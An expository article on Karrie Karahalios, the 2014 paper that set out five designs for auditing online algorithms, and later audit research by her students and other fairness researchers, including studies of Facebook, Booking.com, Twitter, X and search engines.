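# Karrie Karahalios's influence on algorithm auditing through her students and the 2014 audit designs

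## Karahalios's Illinois research and the 2014 audit designs

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of how an algorithm behaves in use. Researchers run audits to find out whether a search engine, social media feed or hiring site discriminates against some users or harms them in other ways. Companies rarely show their code to outsiders, so auditors mostly compare a system's inputs with its outputs. In a 2014 paper, the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios and three colleagues set out five ways to audit an online platform. Any influence she has had on the field has come mainly through that paper and through former students such as Motahhare Eslami and Eric Gilbert.

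Karahalios earned her doctorate in media arts and sciences at MIT in 2004 and then taught computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where her group studied the social cues that people give and pick up online. She returned to MIT as a full professor in September 2025. The MIT Media Lab announced the appointment that year and credited her with "co-developing" the concept of algorithmic audits. She had collaborators at every stage of that work.

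### What Facebook left out

In 2013 Karahalios and her colleagues brought 40 Facebook users into a laboratory and showed them the posts that Facebook's software had kept out of their news feeds. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) published the results in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*. The title quotes a participant who had never seen a certain friend's posts and thought this was because they were not close.

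Participants logged into the team's tool, FeedVis, with their own Facebook accounts. It collected up to a week of posts and displayed them in two columns. The left column showed everything the participant's friends had posted, and the right column showed only what Facebook had placed in the feed. Another screen grouped friends by whether their posts appeared in the feed almost always, about half the time or hardly ever. Participants could then move friends and posts around to build the feed they preferred.

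Before opening FeedVis, the interviewers asked each person whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They thought that if they missed a post, they had scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

The length of the left-hand column shocked many participants, and some were angry, especially when the hidden posts came from family or close friends. Seven had believed that a friend never posted. But the anger often faded within the session, and more than half of the participants came to appreciate the filter once they saw how much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and chatter between other people. On average they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. When the researchers wrote to them two to six months later, 30 replied. Of these,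 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Twenty-one had started to steer it, for instance by changing their settings or thinking harder about what they "liked", and one had quit Facebook.

The 62.5% is not an estimate for Facebook users in general. The team matched its sample to the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, but recruited in and around one university town, and just over half of the participants worked or studied at the university. The study had no control group, and the later changes in behaviour were self-reported. It does show that daily users of a system could be unaware of its most important feature and could draw wrong conclusions about their friends as a result.

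Twelve of the 15 participants who knew about the filter had worked it out by noticing that some friends turned up constantly and others never, or by visiting a friend's page and finding posts that had not reached their own feed. One, with about 900 friends, felt that only 30 of them ever appeared. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to awareness, but active use did. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook gave page managers figures on how many people each post had reached.

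Ordinary users can detect a hidden algorithm through small tests. Eslami later studied this practice with Shen, DeVos and colleagues in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). Finding out what the algorithm does is harder. In a 2016 follow-up, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, interviews with 40 Facebook users yielded ten "folk theories" of how the feed chose its posts, some of which surprised the researchers. Users who see only their own feed can't tell whether an odd result is a quirk or the way the system treats a whole group. Detecting discrimination requires comparing many users.

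### From the audit study to the algorithm audit

At a Seattle workshop in May 2014, Karahalios's team proposed adapting the audit study, a method social scientists already used for such comparisons (Sandvig, Hamilton et al., 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*). US government economists had developed this type of field experiment in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing.

In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés of equal quality, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. The white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview, according to a later survey by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), which is also titled *Auditing Algorithms* and was co-written by Karahalios and Sandvig. If researchers assign the names at random and keep everything else equal, they can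 attribute the gap to the name. The employers do not consent and lose some time reading fake applications, but scholars have generally accepted this because the evidence is so valuable.

Auditing an online platform requires different methods from auditing many employers or landlords. A housing audit in the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. On the internet, a few firms dominate. Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries, so an audit of search engines there is an audit of Google. Each platform also has its own accounts and interface, so auditors have to build software for each one. Because results are personalised, one person's experience is a poor guide to anyone else's, and a serious test needs a great many observations. An audit of one named company also gives that company a reason to fight back. Sandvig and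 colleagues compared such audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry.

### Five designs, one question

If a job site were suspected of showing advertisements for well-paid jobs mostly to men, each of the five designs would offer a different way to investigate.

In a code audit, researchers obtain a site's program and read it, without needing to use the site. Air travel offered a precedent. American Airlines had used its booking system, SABRE, to push its own flights up the list, and in 1984 US regulators ordered such systems to disclose how they ranked flights. Sandvig and colleagues nonetheless judged this design unlikely to work, because platforms guard their code as a trade secret and publishing it would help spammers as well as researchers. Even the discussion site Reddit, which published most of its code, kept one part secret because of spammers. The legal scholar Frank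 Pasquale had suggested handing code to trusted experts in confidence, which would keep it from spammers but not make it easier to interpret. The job site's code would more likely contain a formula that scores each advertisement for each visitor from many inputs, such as past clicks, than a line telling it to hide good jobs from women. The formula's effect on women would depend on data that the code does not contain. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and some resorted to feeding it data to see what came out.

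A noninvasive user audit relies on people who are using the site anyway. The researchers would recruit men and women who are looking for work and ask which advertisements they had seen, or have them install a browser add-on that saves the pages. This leaves the platform undisturbed and carries little legal risk. It can show that women saw fewer advertisements for well-paid posts, but not why, because the women may have searched for different jobs. The sample also has to include enough people from every group that might be at a disadvantage, which is expensive. If the researchers rely on questions alone, the answers may also be inaccurate, since in other surveys people's accounts of their own behaviour have been wrong as much as half the time.

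In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform many requests and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* had used this approach to list the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. On the job site, a script could copy every public advertisement and perhaps any targeting information published with it. But a script that is not posing as a person has no gender, so it would be poorly suited to this question. The lack of random assignment also leaves causes uncertain. The main weakness was legal. Many sites' terms of service forbid automated downloading, and breaking those terms could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law that penalises unauthorised access to computers. One of the four authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the act. Karahalios later challenged the act in court.

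A sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users, comes closest to the résumé experiment. The researchers would create several hundred accounts on the job site with the same age, education and work history, make half of them male and half female, run identical searches from all of them and count the advertisements. A gap too large to be chance would show that the stated gender made the difference, but not whether an advertiser had asked for men or the site's software had learned to favour them. The design also suits subjects that real people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. Its weakness is that the accounts are fake. They expose the researchers to the CFAA as scraping does, and the platform can complain that false data harm it. Enough fake job-seekers might also change the behaviour that the researchers are trying to measure.

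A crowdsourced or collaborative audit replaces the programs with people. The researchers might pay several hundred workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to open accounts with a randomly assigned male or female profile, run the same searches and save the results. They could then draw much the same conclusion as from sock puppets. If the workers used their own identities instead, nobody would have to deceive the site, but the profiles would no longer be randomly assigned. Paying workers is expensive, so the paper also describes a version with volunteers. The nearest existing example of that version was BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel site Priceline pooled their bids for hotel rooms. They had come to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false.

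Sandvig and colleagues called this last design the most useful and promising of the five, a ranking that depended heavily on the law as it stood in 2014. Crowdsourced testers and sock puppets can both run more tests than a handful of research assistants, and both can explore subjects that ordinary users would keep to themselves. By the authors' account, the two designs differ only in whether the tester is a program or a person. Programs are arguably better experimental instruments, since two fake accounts can match in everything except gender, which is impossible with two people. But the authors thought that a person using a website was unlikely to violate the CFAA, though they admitted that it seemed absurd for the law to treat a program doing the same thing differently.

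That July, three of the four authors presented the work at Harvard, and Matias (2014) wrote up the event in *A Social Science Audit for Facebook’s News Feed?* The Facebook study was presented there as a first step towards a collaborative audit. By the paper's own definitions, it was closer to a noninvasive user audit, since participants used their own accounts and the team did not compare groups for discrimination. The column of "all" posts also left out those caught by Facebook's spam filter, which came to light when someone asked what the column contained. Sandvig replied that the researchers had no way to get the missing posts.

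Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar in the audience, wondered whether "audit" was the right word, since only the sock puppet design resembles the classic audit study. The objection is fair, because reading code, surveying users and scraping pages involve no random assignment, and the authors had conceded in the paper that they were stretching the term. Sandvig answered that the metaphor was imperfect but gave researchers somewhere to start.

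### Who deserves the credit

Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, was the first and corresponding author of the four-person 2014 paper. The artist and media historian Kevin Hamilton, Karahalios, and the game theorist Cedric Langbort, who worked in aerospace engineering, were all at Illinois. Those three are listed alphabetically after Sandvig, so the order doesn't show how they divided the work. In the Harvard talk, Sandvig explained the five designs, Karahalios presented the Facebook study, and Langbort discussed what should come next. These roles and Sandvig's place as first author suggest that he led the work on the designs. Karahalios has a stronger claim to the Facebook research, although Eslami was its first author and Sandvig and Hamilton were also co-authors.

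According to the author note for *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book by eleven specialists, members of the group "coined the term algorithm audit in 2014". The note is quoted here as the bookseller Agenda Bookshop reproduces it. The group includes Sandvig, Karahalios and Eslami, according to a 2026 notice of the book from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The claim fits the 2014 paper, which introduces "algorithm audits" as its own proposal, although the practice is older than the term.

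In November 2010 Benjamin Edelman tested whether Google was favouring its own services. In *Hard-Coding Bias in Google "Algorithmic" Search Results*, Edelman (2010) compared searches with and without a comma at the end. A search for "acne" put Google Health at the top of the page, while a search for "acne," removed it. A comma should barely affect an ordinary ranking algorithm, so Edelman inferred that Google's staff had set the result by hand. The same pattern held for all 2,642 terms on Google's list of health topics. Edelman, who disclosed that he worked as a consultant for competitors of Google, called the test a diagnostic procedure and drew the parallel with airline booking systems four years before the Seattle paper opened with it. Sandvig and colleagues cited him as an example of individual trial and error, which understates the scale of his test.

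Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) is closer still to what the 2014 authors had in mind. Sweeney searched for 2,184 names of real people on two websites that carried Google's ads. Many of the first names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. On the site that carried more of the ads, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. The study was a systematic, statistical test for racial discrimination on a named platform, more than a year before the Seattle workshop. The 2014 paper does not cite it, though Sandvig told the Harvard audience two months later that audits were a way to start answering questions Sweeney had raised.

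In a later survey with Metaxa and colleagues, Karahalios and Sandvig acknowledge this longer history. They open with Sweeney's study, call her method "the algorithm audit" and refer to two decades of such work. Their 2014 achievement with two coauthors was therefore narrower, but still real. The four named the practice, tied it to the audit study and sorted the available methods by what each could prove and what it would risk.

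## What Eslami and Gilbert studied after Illinois

*Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017), an audit from Karahalios's group, compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three websites. One site's ratings were up to 37% higher than the others', and low- to medium-quality hotels gained the most. The study also followed users who had noticed the problem themselves.

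The site, Booking.com, asked guests to grade several aspects of their stay and calculated an overall score from the answers. Guests who picked the lowest grade for everything expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. A minimum of 2.5 raises low scores but doesn't change perfect ones, which would explain why weaker hotels benefited.

The researchers found 162 reviewers who had discovered the bias on their own and used their hotel reviews to warn other guests. Some tried to reverse-engineer the formula, others tried to correct the score, and some made clear that they no longer trusted the site. The comparison of the three sites supported their claims. But the sample included only people who had noticed the bias and written about it, so it can't show how many guests missed it.

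Karahalios supervised both lead authors. She supervised Eslami's doctoral thesis, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019), which the university lists under the surname Eslamimehdiabadi, and chaired its committee. Vaccaro's CV lists Karahalios as adviser for a doctorate completed in 2020. Karahalios had earlier supervised Eric Gilbert's thesis, *Computing tie strength* (2011). Sandvig sat on all three committees and Hamilton on two, so the students' training can't be credited to Karahalios alone.

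Vaccaro had ties to both the 2014 project and the Facebook research. In 2015 Vaccaro and the 2014 paper's four authors wrote a workshop paper on whether researchers must obey websites' terms of service, the main legal obstacle to scraping audits. Vaccaro later moved to the University of California San Diego and has worked mostly on content moderation, including how users can contest a platform's decisions.

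### Everyday audits

Eslami went to Carnegie Mellon University, where she co-wrote *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, which includes the Booking.com guests as one of its 15 cases. Shen and colleagues defined an everyday audit as one in which users notice, test and publicise an algorithm's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They started from cases they knew and searched news sites and social media for more. The users could be experts, and one case is Sweeney's study of arrest-record ads, which began when she searched for her own name.

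The paper divides an everyday audit into four phases. Someone comes across a problem (initiation) and tells other people (awareness raising). Users then propose explanations and test them (hypothesising and testing). Finally, the company changes its system or users find another remedy (remediation). Many audits stop before this last phase, and users may go back and forth between phases.

Twitter's image previews provided the fullest example. In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the colleague out. Madland flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users joined in, including one who put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain the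 result, users swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it. After press coverage, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control.

An earlier complaint about the same software concerned a picture of two women and two men that the news site VentureBeat tweeted in January 2019. The preview cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Only a handful of people discussed it, although the user who raised the problem had about as many followers as Madland. Shen and colleagues wondered whether the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, but left the question open.

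Wide publicity also doesn't show that users are right. From about 2011, small business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums and watched what happened to their reviews after a sales call. Some reviewers posted new reviews to see whether they would stay visible. Others on the forums suggested instead that the filter was more likely to hide reviews by people with few friends or no profile picture. The dispute was widely publicized and led to lawsuits, but the owners never proved their case and the courts rejected it. Shen and colleagues put the number of lawsuits at almost 700. This looks like a mistake, since an article they cite for it is about nearly 700 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission.

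The bias on Booking.com was real, but few people heard about it. Guests could talk to each other only in their reviews, and they had less at stake than a restaurant owner whose income depends on ratings. Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues thought this was probably an indirect result of the complaints, though the timing alone doesn't establish that.

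### What changed from the 2014 design

Sandvig and colleagues had recommended crowdsourced audits, in which researchers set the tasks and interpret the results. The testers usually work alone and may not be regular users of the platform. In an everyday audit, users decide what to test and argue about what the results mean.

The argument for giving users this control is that they notice things experts don't think to look for. Kenneth Holstein, who shared senior authorship of the paper with Eslami, had earlier interviewed a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software. The team learned only after release, from users, that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

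The contrast with the 2014 paper is less sharp than Shen and colleagues suggest. They mostly compare everyday audits with paid work on Mechanical Turk, but the 2014 paper's closest example of a volunteer audit, the Priceline customers' site BiddingForTravel, would fit the later definition of an everyday audit quite well.

The 2014 paper directly influenced Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and their colleagues, who took their definition of auditing from it and used its five designs to describe existing methods. They used it largely to explain what those methods miss. Their own idea also drew on Holstein's interviews with industry and on older theories of how people resist authority in daily life. Shen and DeVos were joint first authors of the later paper.

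### Watching people look for bias

Most of the 15 cases had already attracted attention, so they showed little about how an ordinary person finds a problem. For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues recruited 23 people and watched them try to find problems.

Each participant first spent about an hour on Google Images, thinking aloud. The researchers began with searches whose results they already considered skewed, such as "thug", which brought up mostly Black men. Participants generally spotted the bias the researchers had in mind, and often others. Many remarked on the absence of disabled people in pictures of weddings, for example. Participants then made up their own searches.

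For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible harms on any website or app. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. The researchers paid $5 a report, up to $30, and encouraged people to send cases they were unsure about. In 77 reports, slightly under half, participants described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm, though these were their own judgments rather than confirmed harms.

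People's own experience tended to shape what they looked for. One participant who described herself as plus-size noticed that pictures of a "group of people" showed little variety in body size. Experience also led people to opposite conclusions. Looking at results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented and another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Some expected to find bias and decided on little evidence that they had. Others trusted the search engine too much. One saw mostly women in the results for an occupation and concluded that it must be a mostly female field.

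In four workshops, groups of three to five participants then examined some of the reports. One group discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending videos by or for men after a user searched for beginners' videos on game design. The group wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether the browser had been in private mode, but the report did not include this information. Working together helped people see what evidence they lacked.

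The sample was small and deliberately uneven, since the team first invited people from marginalised groups. Women made up 61% of participants, and nobody who volunteered called themselves "very conservative". Google Images also makes the task easier than most systems would, because it shows dozens of results side by side. No experts did the same searches for comparison, so the study can't test the claim that users find what experts miss.

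### What companies do with the reports

Usually only the company can repair a fault that users publicise. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users in tests for bias. The practitioners did so mainly because their own teams had blind spots. On one product, none of the developers spoke the language the software was supposed to handle. Five practitioners also wanted users' own words to help persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

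The practitioners had trouble interpreting the answers they received. In ordinary crowdsourced work, a company can discard the answers of someone who disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises an insult. One practitioner imagined an "auditor number 39" who alone finds a sentence offensive and is overruled by a majority vote. Yet all 12 said that managers and colleagues wanted clear numbers. When one practitioner offered "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager said this was distracting and counterproductive.

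Even a convincing report might not lead to a fix. Eight of the 12 said companies would prioritise some users' complaints over others'. One admitted that the business team would have to favour a group of researchers from a major institute over a single user from a community college. Six worried about bad publicity, and one recalled users who searched for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it.

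This differs from the audits Karahalios and her co-authors proposed in 2014, which were mostly for outsiders investigating a platform that might not cooperate. In the companies' version, the platform recruits the testers, receives the reports and can keep them private. Users can more directly reach the people who can fix a fault, but they have less power to embarrass a company that refuses to fix it.

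Eslami's group tried to make the reports more useful with a website, WeAudit. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 people test Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. All of them struggled to explain what was wrong with a picture even when they sensed a problem. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and saw that all the poor people wore the same style of clothes, but couldn't say why this was troubling. Examples helped people get started, though some then tried little beyond them.

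The website therefore shows the results of two prompts side by side, such as "a politician giving a speech" and "a politician's secretary giving a speech". A bank of 50 examples steers users away from subjects they have already reported, and users can also see which harms others have neglected. In the report form, they describe what they saw, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Other users can discuss the report or check it. One question in the check is whether they understand why the writer finds the picture harmful. They can understand this without agreeing, so a minority complaint can pass.

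Forty-five people used WeAudit for three weeks, and ten industry practitioners then reviewed their reports. Deng and colleagues concluded that the site helped users notice harms they might have overlooked. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine adding the system to their own work, but the study did not show that the reports led to repairs. The best evidence of repairs in this line of research still comes from individual cases such as Twitter's.

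These studies also can't show how common a harm is. Users test whatever occurs to them and report what looks bad, so there is no representative sample of outputs to compare the reports with. A single example is sometimes enough to show that something has to change, as when Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas". But a claim that a system treats one group worse than another usually needs a systematic comparison like Sweeney's.

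*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's latest design, in which AI agents suggest prompts, flag possible failures and draft the report, while a person investigates and company staff review the combined findings. This could save a great deal of effort, but if people mostly follow the agents' suggestions, it could also narrow the search, as the examples did for some of the WeAudit testers.

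### Gilbert and the audit of X

Gilbert's career is much weaker evidence that the 2014 designs spread through Karahalios's students. Gilbert completed the Illinois doctorate more than three years before the designs appeared, and its subject was tie strength, a sociological term for how close two people are. Social media sites tended to treat all of a user's contacts alike, so Gilbert built a model that estimated closeness from data such as how recently two people had been in touch. The model separated strong ties from weak ones with nearly 89% accuracy. Gilbert then used it to build a Twitter application called We Meddle.

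Gilbert and Karahalios were still writing about tie strength together in October 2014, five months after the Seattle workshop, when they published *Computing and Building Around Tie Strength in Social Media*, a survey of more than 100 pages (Gilbert and Karahalios, 2014). Gilbert's later work has mainly concerned online communities and moderation, but it overlaps with Eslami's at a few points. In 2019 Gilbert, Eslami, Vaccaro and Karahalios wrote a paper with others on users' attitudes to secrecy at online review sites. Shen and colleagues also borrowed an idea from Gilbert and Catherine Grevet, that designers can try out a new social tool on an existing platform instead of building an audience from nothing.

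Gilbert's clearest contribution to auditing was a test of how X, formerly Twitter, handles nude images posted without the subject's consent. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images, so no real person was exposed. They reported 25 under X's non-consensual nudity policy and 25 as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

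| Reporting route | Images reported | Images removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25 (100%) | Within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 (0%) | None in three weeks |

Chance can't plausibly explain such a split. X removed the images quickly when the complaint was made under copyright law, so it was clearly able to do so. The study doesn't show whether software or staff made the decisions, so it is an audit of X's reporting process and not necessarily of an algorithm.

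Copyright claims do not work this well everywhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), another study Gilbert co-authored, found that web hosts as a whole removed only 4% of reported addresses within 48 hours. People most often reported small sites, not large platforms like X, for non-commercial images of this kind. The X audit also predates the Take It Down Act's removal duty, which took effect in May 2026. According to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, platforms must now remove verified AI-generated images of this kind within 48 hours of a report.

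The X audit could have drawn on either tradition. Li and colleagues use the social scientists' term, "audit study", and they vary the reporting route much as the résumé experiments varied the applicant's name. Their audit also resembles the sock puppet design of 2014, since the researchers supplied the test material themselves instead of relying on real victims' reports. But that design also derives from the résumé experiments, so the resemblance doesn't establish which source the team used. Karahalios was not among the paper's seven authors, and Gilbert was listed last.

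## How fairness researchers used and criticised the audit designs

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of published audits, Bandy (2021) reported that the 2014 paper had about 300 citations on Google Scholar by August 2020. An essay on the relevance of algorithms by Tarleton Gillespie, the media scholar who had questioned the word "audit" at Harvard, had 1,500 citations.

Some of those citations show only that the researchers knew of the 2014 paper. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), on audits of social media under EU law, lists it in its references, as does *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which reports that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce. Better evidence of the paper's influence comes from researchers who planned an audit around its five designs, sorted other people's audits by them, or found that the designs needed changing.

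### Choosing a design

*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) examined whether YouTube recommends misinformation about abortion. The researchers considered all five designs and chose one close to the sock puppet audit, because it gave them the most freedom to manipulate fake users and collect data.

In *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019), Bandy and Diakopoulos used three of the designs to audit Apple News. Crowd workers showed how much the app personalised its stories in practice, and sock puppets could isolate a single variable. Scraping was best for collecting data over a long period, which crowd workers did not do consistently. But the scraper ran on a simulated iPhone that posed as a user, so Bandy and Diakopoulos called this method "somewhat of a hybrid" with a sock puppet audit.

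Researchers have also disagreed about what the names of the designs mean. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) draws on the 2014 list but describes crowdsourced audits as observing real people with their existing profiles and browsing histories, which is closer to the 2014 paper's noninvasive user audit. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) applied the noninvasive label to such a project, in which the news site The Markup asked a panel of people to install a browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts.

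### What the reviews counted

Bandy found 506 records in a database of academic papers and added 36 from other sources. After screening, 62 audits remained, which he sorted mainly by the kind of problem they examined. Twenty-one looked for discrimination. Another 29 looked for distortion, where an algorithm gives a misleading picture of the world, for instance by favouring one party's news. Five concerned the misuse of people's data or content, and seven plain errors.

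He also sorted the audits by method, using definitions he credited to the 2014 paper. His list leaves out that paper's noninvasive user audit and adds the "carrier puppet" audit, in which the researchers' activity affects the real system and may affect other people. In one example, researchers placed real Facebook advertisements for careers in science and technology. Fewer women than men saw them, although the researchers had not targeted either sex.

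Bandy excluded nine papers because they studied users rather than the algorithm. Karahalios's Facebook study is not among the 62 he included, but at least three other studies she co-wrote are. One is the Booking.com audit. Another used sock puppets, or fake users, to test online housing advertisements. Those posing as white saw more advertisements for housing, while those posing as Black saw more for rent-to-own schemes, which Bandy describes as predatory.

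Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to 176 audits published by the end of 2024. Many modern websites are so complex that researchers need browser automation even to copy a page that looks the same to everyone, so readers can no longer tell much about a study's design from its use of a sock puppet. Urman and colleagues therefore changed the categories again, classifying studies by whether the researchers had imitated a particular kind of user. This resolves the difficulty that Bandy and Diakopoulos had with their simulated iPhone.

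| Method | Bandy: 62 audits | Urman and colleagues: 176 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping without imitating a particular kind of user | 30 | 87 |
| Sock puppets, or scraping that imitates a particular kind of user | 12 | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 32 |
| Carrier puppets, which Urman and colleagues call "repurposing" | 3 | 10 |
| Reading code | 4 | 1 |
| Experiments by the platform itself | not a category | 3 |

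The rows match only roughly, and some audits used more than one method. Urman and colleagues also left out systems that the public can't use directly, such as those in criminal courts, which partly explains why they found fewer code audits. Even so, both reviews show that researchers adopted the terms from 2014 more readily than the advice. Sandvig, Karahalios and their co-authors considered crowdsourcing the most promising design and warned that scraping was legally risky, but scraping became by far the most common method.

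The reviews can't show what share of all audits drew on the 2014 paper. Both teams searched partly by looking for papers that cited it, so their samples over-represent these. Bandy also noticed that his database search had missed many studies from 2015 or earlier, perhaps because their authors did not yet call them audits.

The aim of audits has also shifted. Since 2018, more than two-thirds of each year's audits in the larger review have looked for distortion, while discrimination, the subject of the 2014 paper, has received much less attention. Coverage was also narrow. Of the 176 audits, 100 included data from the United States, 67 examined Google Search, and 32 of the 38 that considered gender treated it as either male or female.

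### The 2021 redefinition

Karahalios and Sandvig helped broaden the aim of audits. In their 2021 survey with Danaë Metaxa, its first author, and other colleagues, they defined an audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. Under this definition, an auditor could look for any fault, not just discrimination. In a University of Pennsylvania lecture, Metaxa illustrates the change with a popular rumour that Uber charges more when a passenger's phone battery is low (Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*). Such pricing would be worth exposing even if it affected every group equally.

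In another respect, the 2021 definition is narrower, because it covers only tests made without access to a system's internals, which rules out reading the code. Metaxa and colleagues also considered studying users "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an audit, so a survey of users alone would not count as one.

They distinguished audits from two kinds of test that companies run themselves. In an A/B test, a company shows people different versions of a product to study how they react, whereas an auditor studies the system. An ordinary software test gives a pass or fail for each case, but the result of an audit may appear only when the auditor combines many cases. Sweeney, for example, had to compare many searches to find that arrest-record advertisements appeared more often with Black-identifying names.

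The survey replaces the choice among five designs with nine sets of decisions, using search engines as the main example. Auditors have to consider law and ethics, choose a topic and an algorithm, and decide when to test, how to collect the data, how to measure personalisation, which parts of the page to record, and how to analyse and report the results. For the job site suspected of hiding well-paid jobs from women, they would decide whether to test it once or for months, and whether to take the results to the company, an academic journal or the public.

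Detecting a difference in a system's outputs is easier than inferring how the system produced it. Sweeney's results could have come from advertisers who deliberately targeted certain names, or from software that learned which advertisements people clicked. Metaxa and colleagues acknowledged that the cause was hard to establish.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) makes the same objection to output-based audits in general, that they reveal effects but explain little about mechanisms. It credits the 2014 paper with first distinguishing the designs, then returns to the design Sandvig and colleagues had thought unlikely to work. Its researchers read the part of X's code available to outsiders and recorded the dead ends they reached. They had no access to X's engineers or to settings the company had not disclosed.

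The 2021 survey also makes the earlier paper's influence harder to trace, because researchers can use terms the 2014 paper introduced without citing it. For example, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) quotes the survey's definition of an audit and cites more recent studies for the sock puppet approach.

### How much reached FAccT

Urman and colleagues describe FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, as a major outlet for audits, but most of the work that developed the 2014 designs appeared elsewhere. Sandvig and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop for communication researchers. Bandy published his review through CSCW, a conference on how people use computers to work together, and the 2021 survey appeared in a journal on human-computer interaction.

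Among FAccT papers, the review that Urman and colleagues presented in 2025 uses the 2014 paper most clearly. Other well-known FAccT papers have a looser connection to it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. One product misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Bandy later listed the study as a scraping audit, but that doesn't show that the 2014 paper inspired it.

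Raji and colleagues (2020) proposed a five-stage procedure for companies to audit their own systems before release: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. *A Code-Level Audit of X* notes that this procedure assumes access to a company's engineers and design documents. The 2014 designs were mostly meant for people without that access.

Metaxa's group has brought outside audits to FAccT more directly. It published a study of New York's bias-audit law there in 2025, and the following year presented an audit of what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about abortion law in the United States. The team compared thousands of answers with each state's law. As Metaxa explained in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), accuracy averaged about 78%, ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont, and was generally lower where abortion was more restricted.

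In 2025 Karahalios published *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* at FAccT with Aditya Karan, Nicholas Vincent and Hari Sundaram. The paper is about groups of people who coordinate their behaviour to change what an algorithm does. It is not about auditing, where researchers usually try to measure a system without disturbing it. Audits clearly have a place at FAccT, but there is little direct evidence that the 2014 paper is the reason.

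### What the critics objected to

Vecchione and colleagues complained that people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. They also traced the method back past the government economists of the 1970s to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In "community self-surveys", residents organised the research and collected the data themselves. Some groups then discussed the results with the organisations they had tested.

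Academics later preferred fictitious applications sent by post or online. A few researchers could send thousands and control every detail, but the people who faced discrimination had much less say in the work. Sock puppet audits can be similarly narrow. Of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest mostly stopped at the interview invitation, although further discrimination often happened afterwards. Similarly, an algorithm might rank candidates fairly, but a manager might then ignore the ranking.

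Companies can dispute even the settings used in an audit. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have set the confidence threshold at the recommended 99%. The ACLU had used the default of 80%, which customers were likely to use too.

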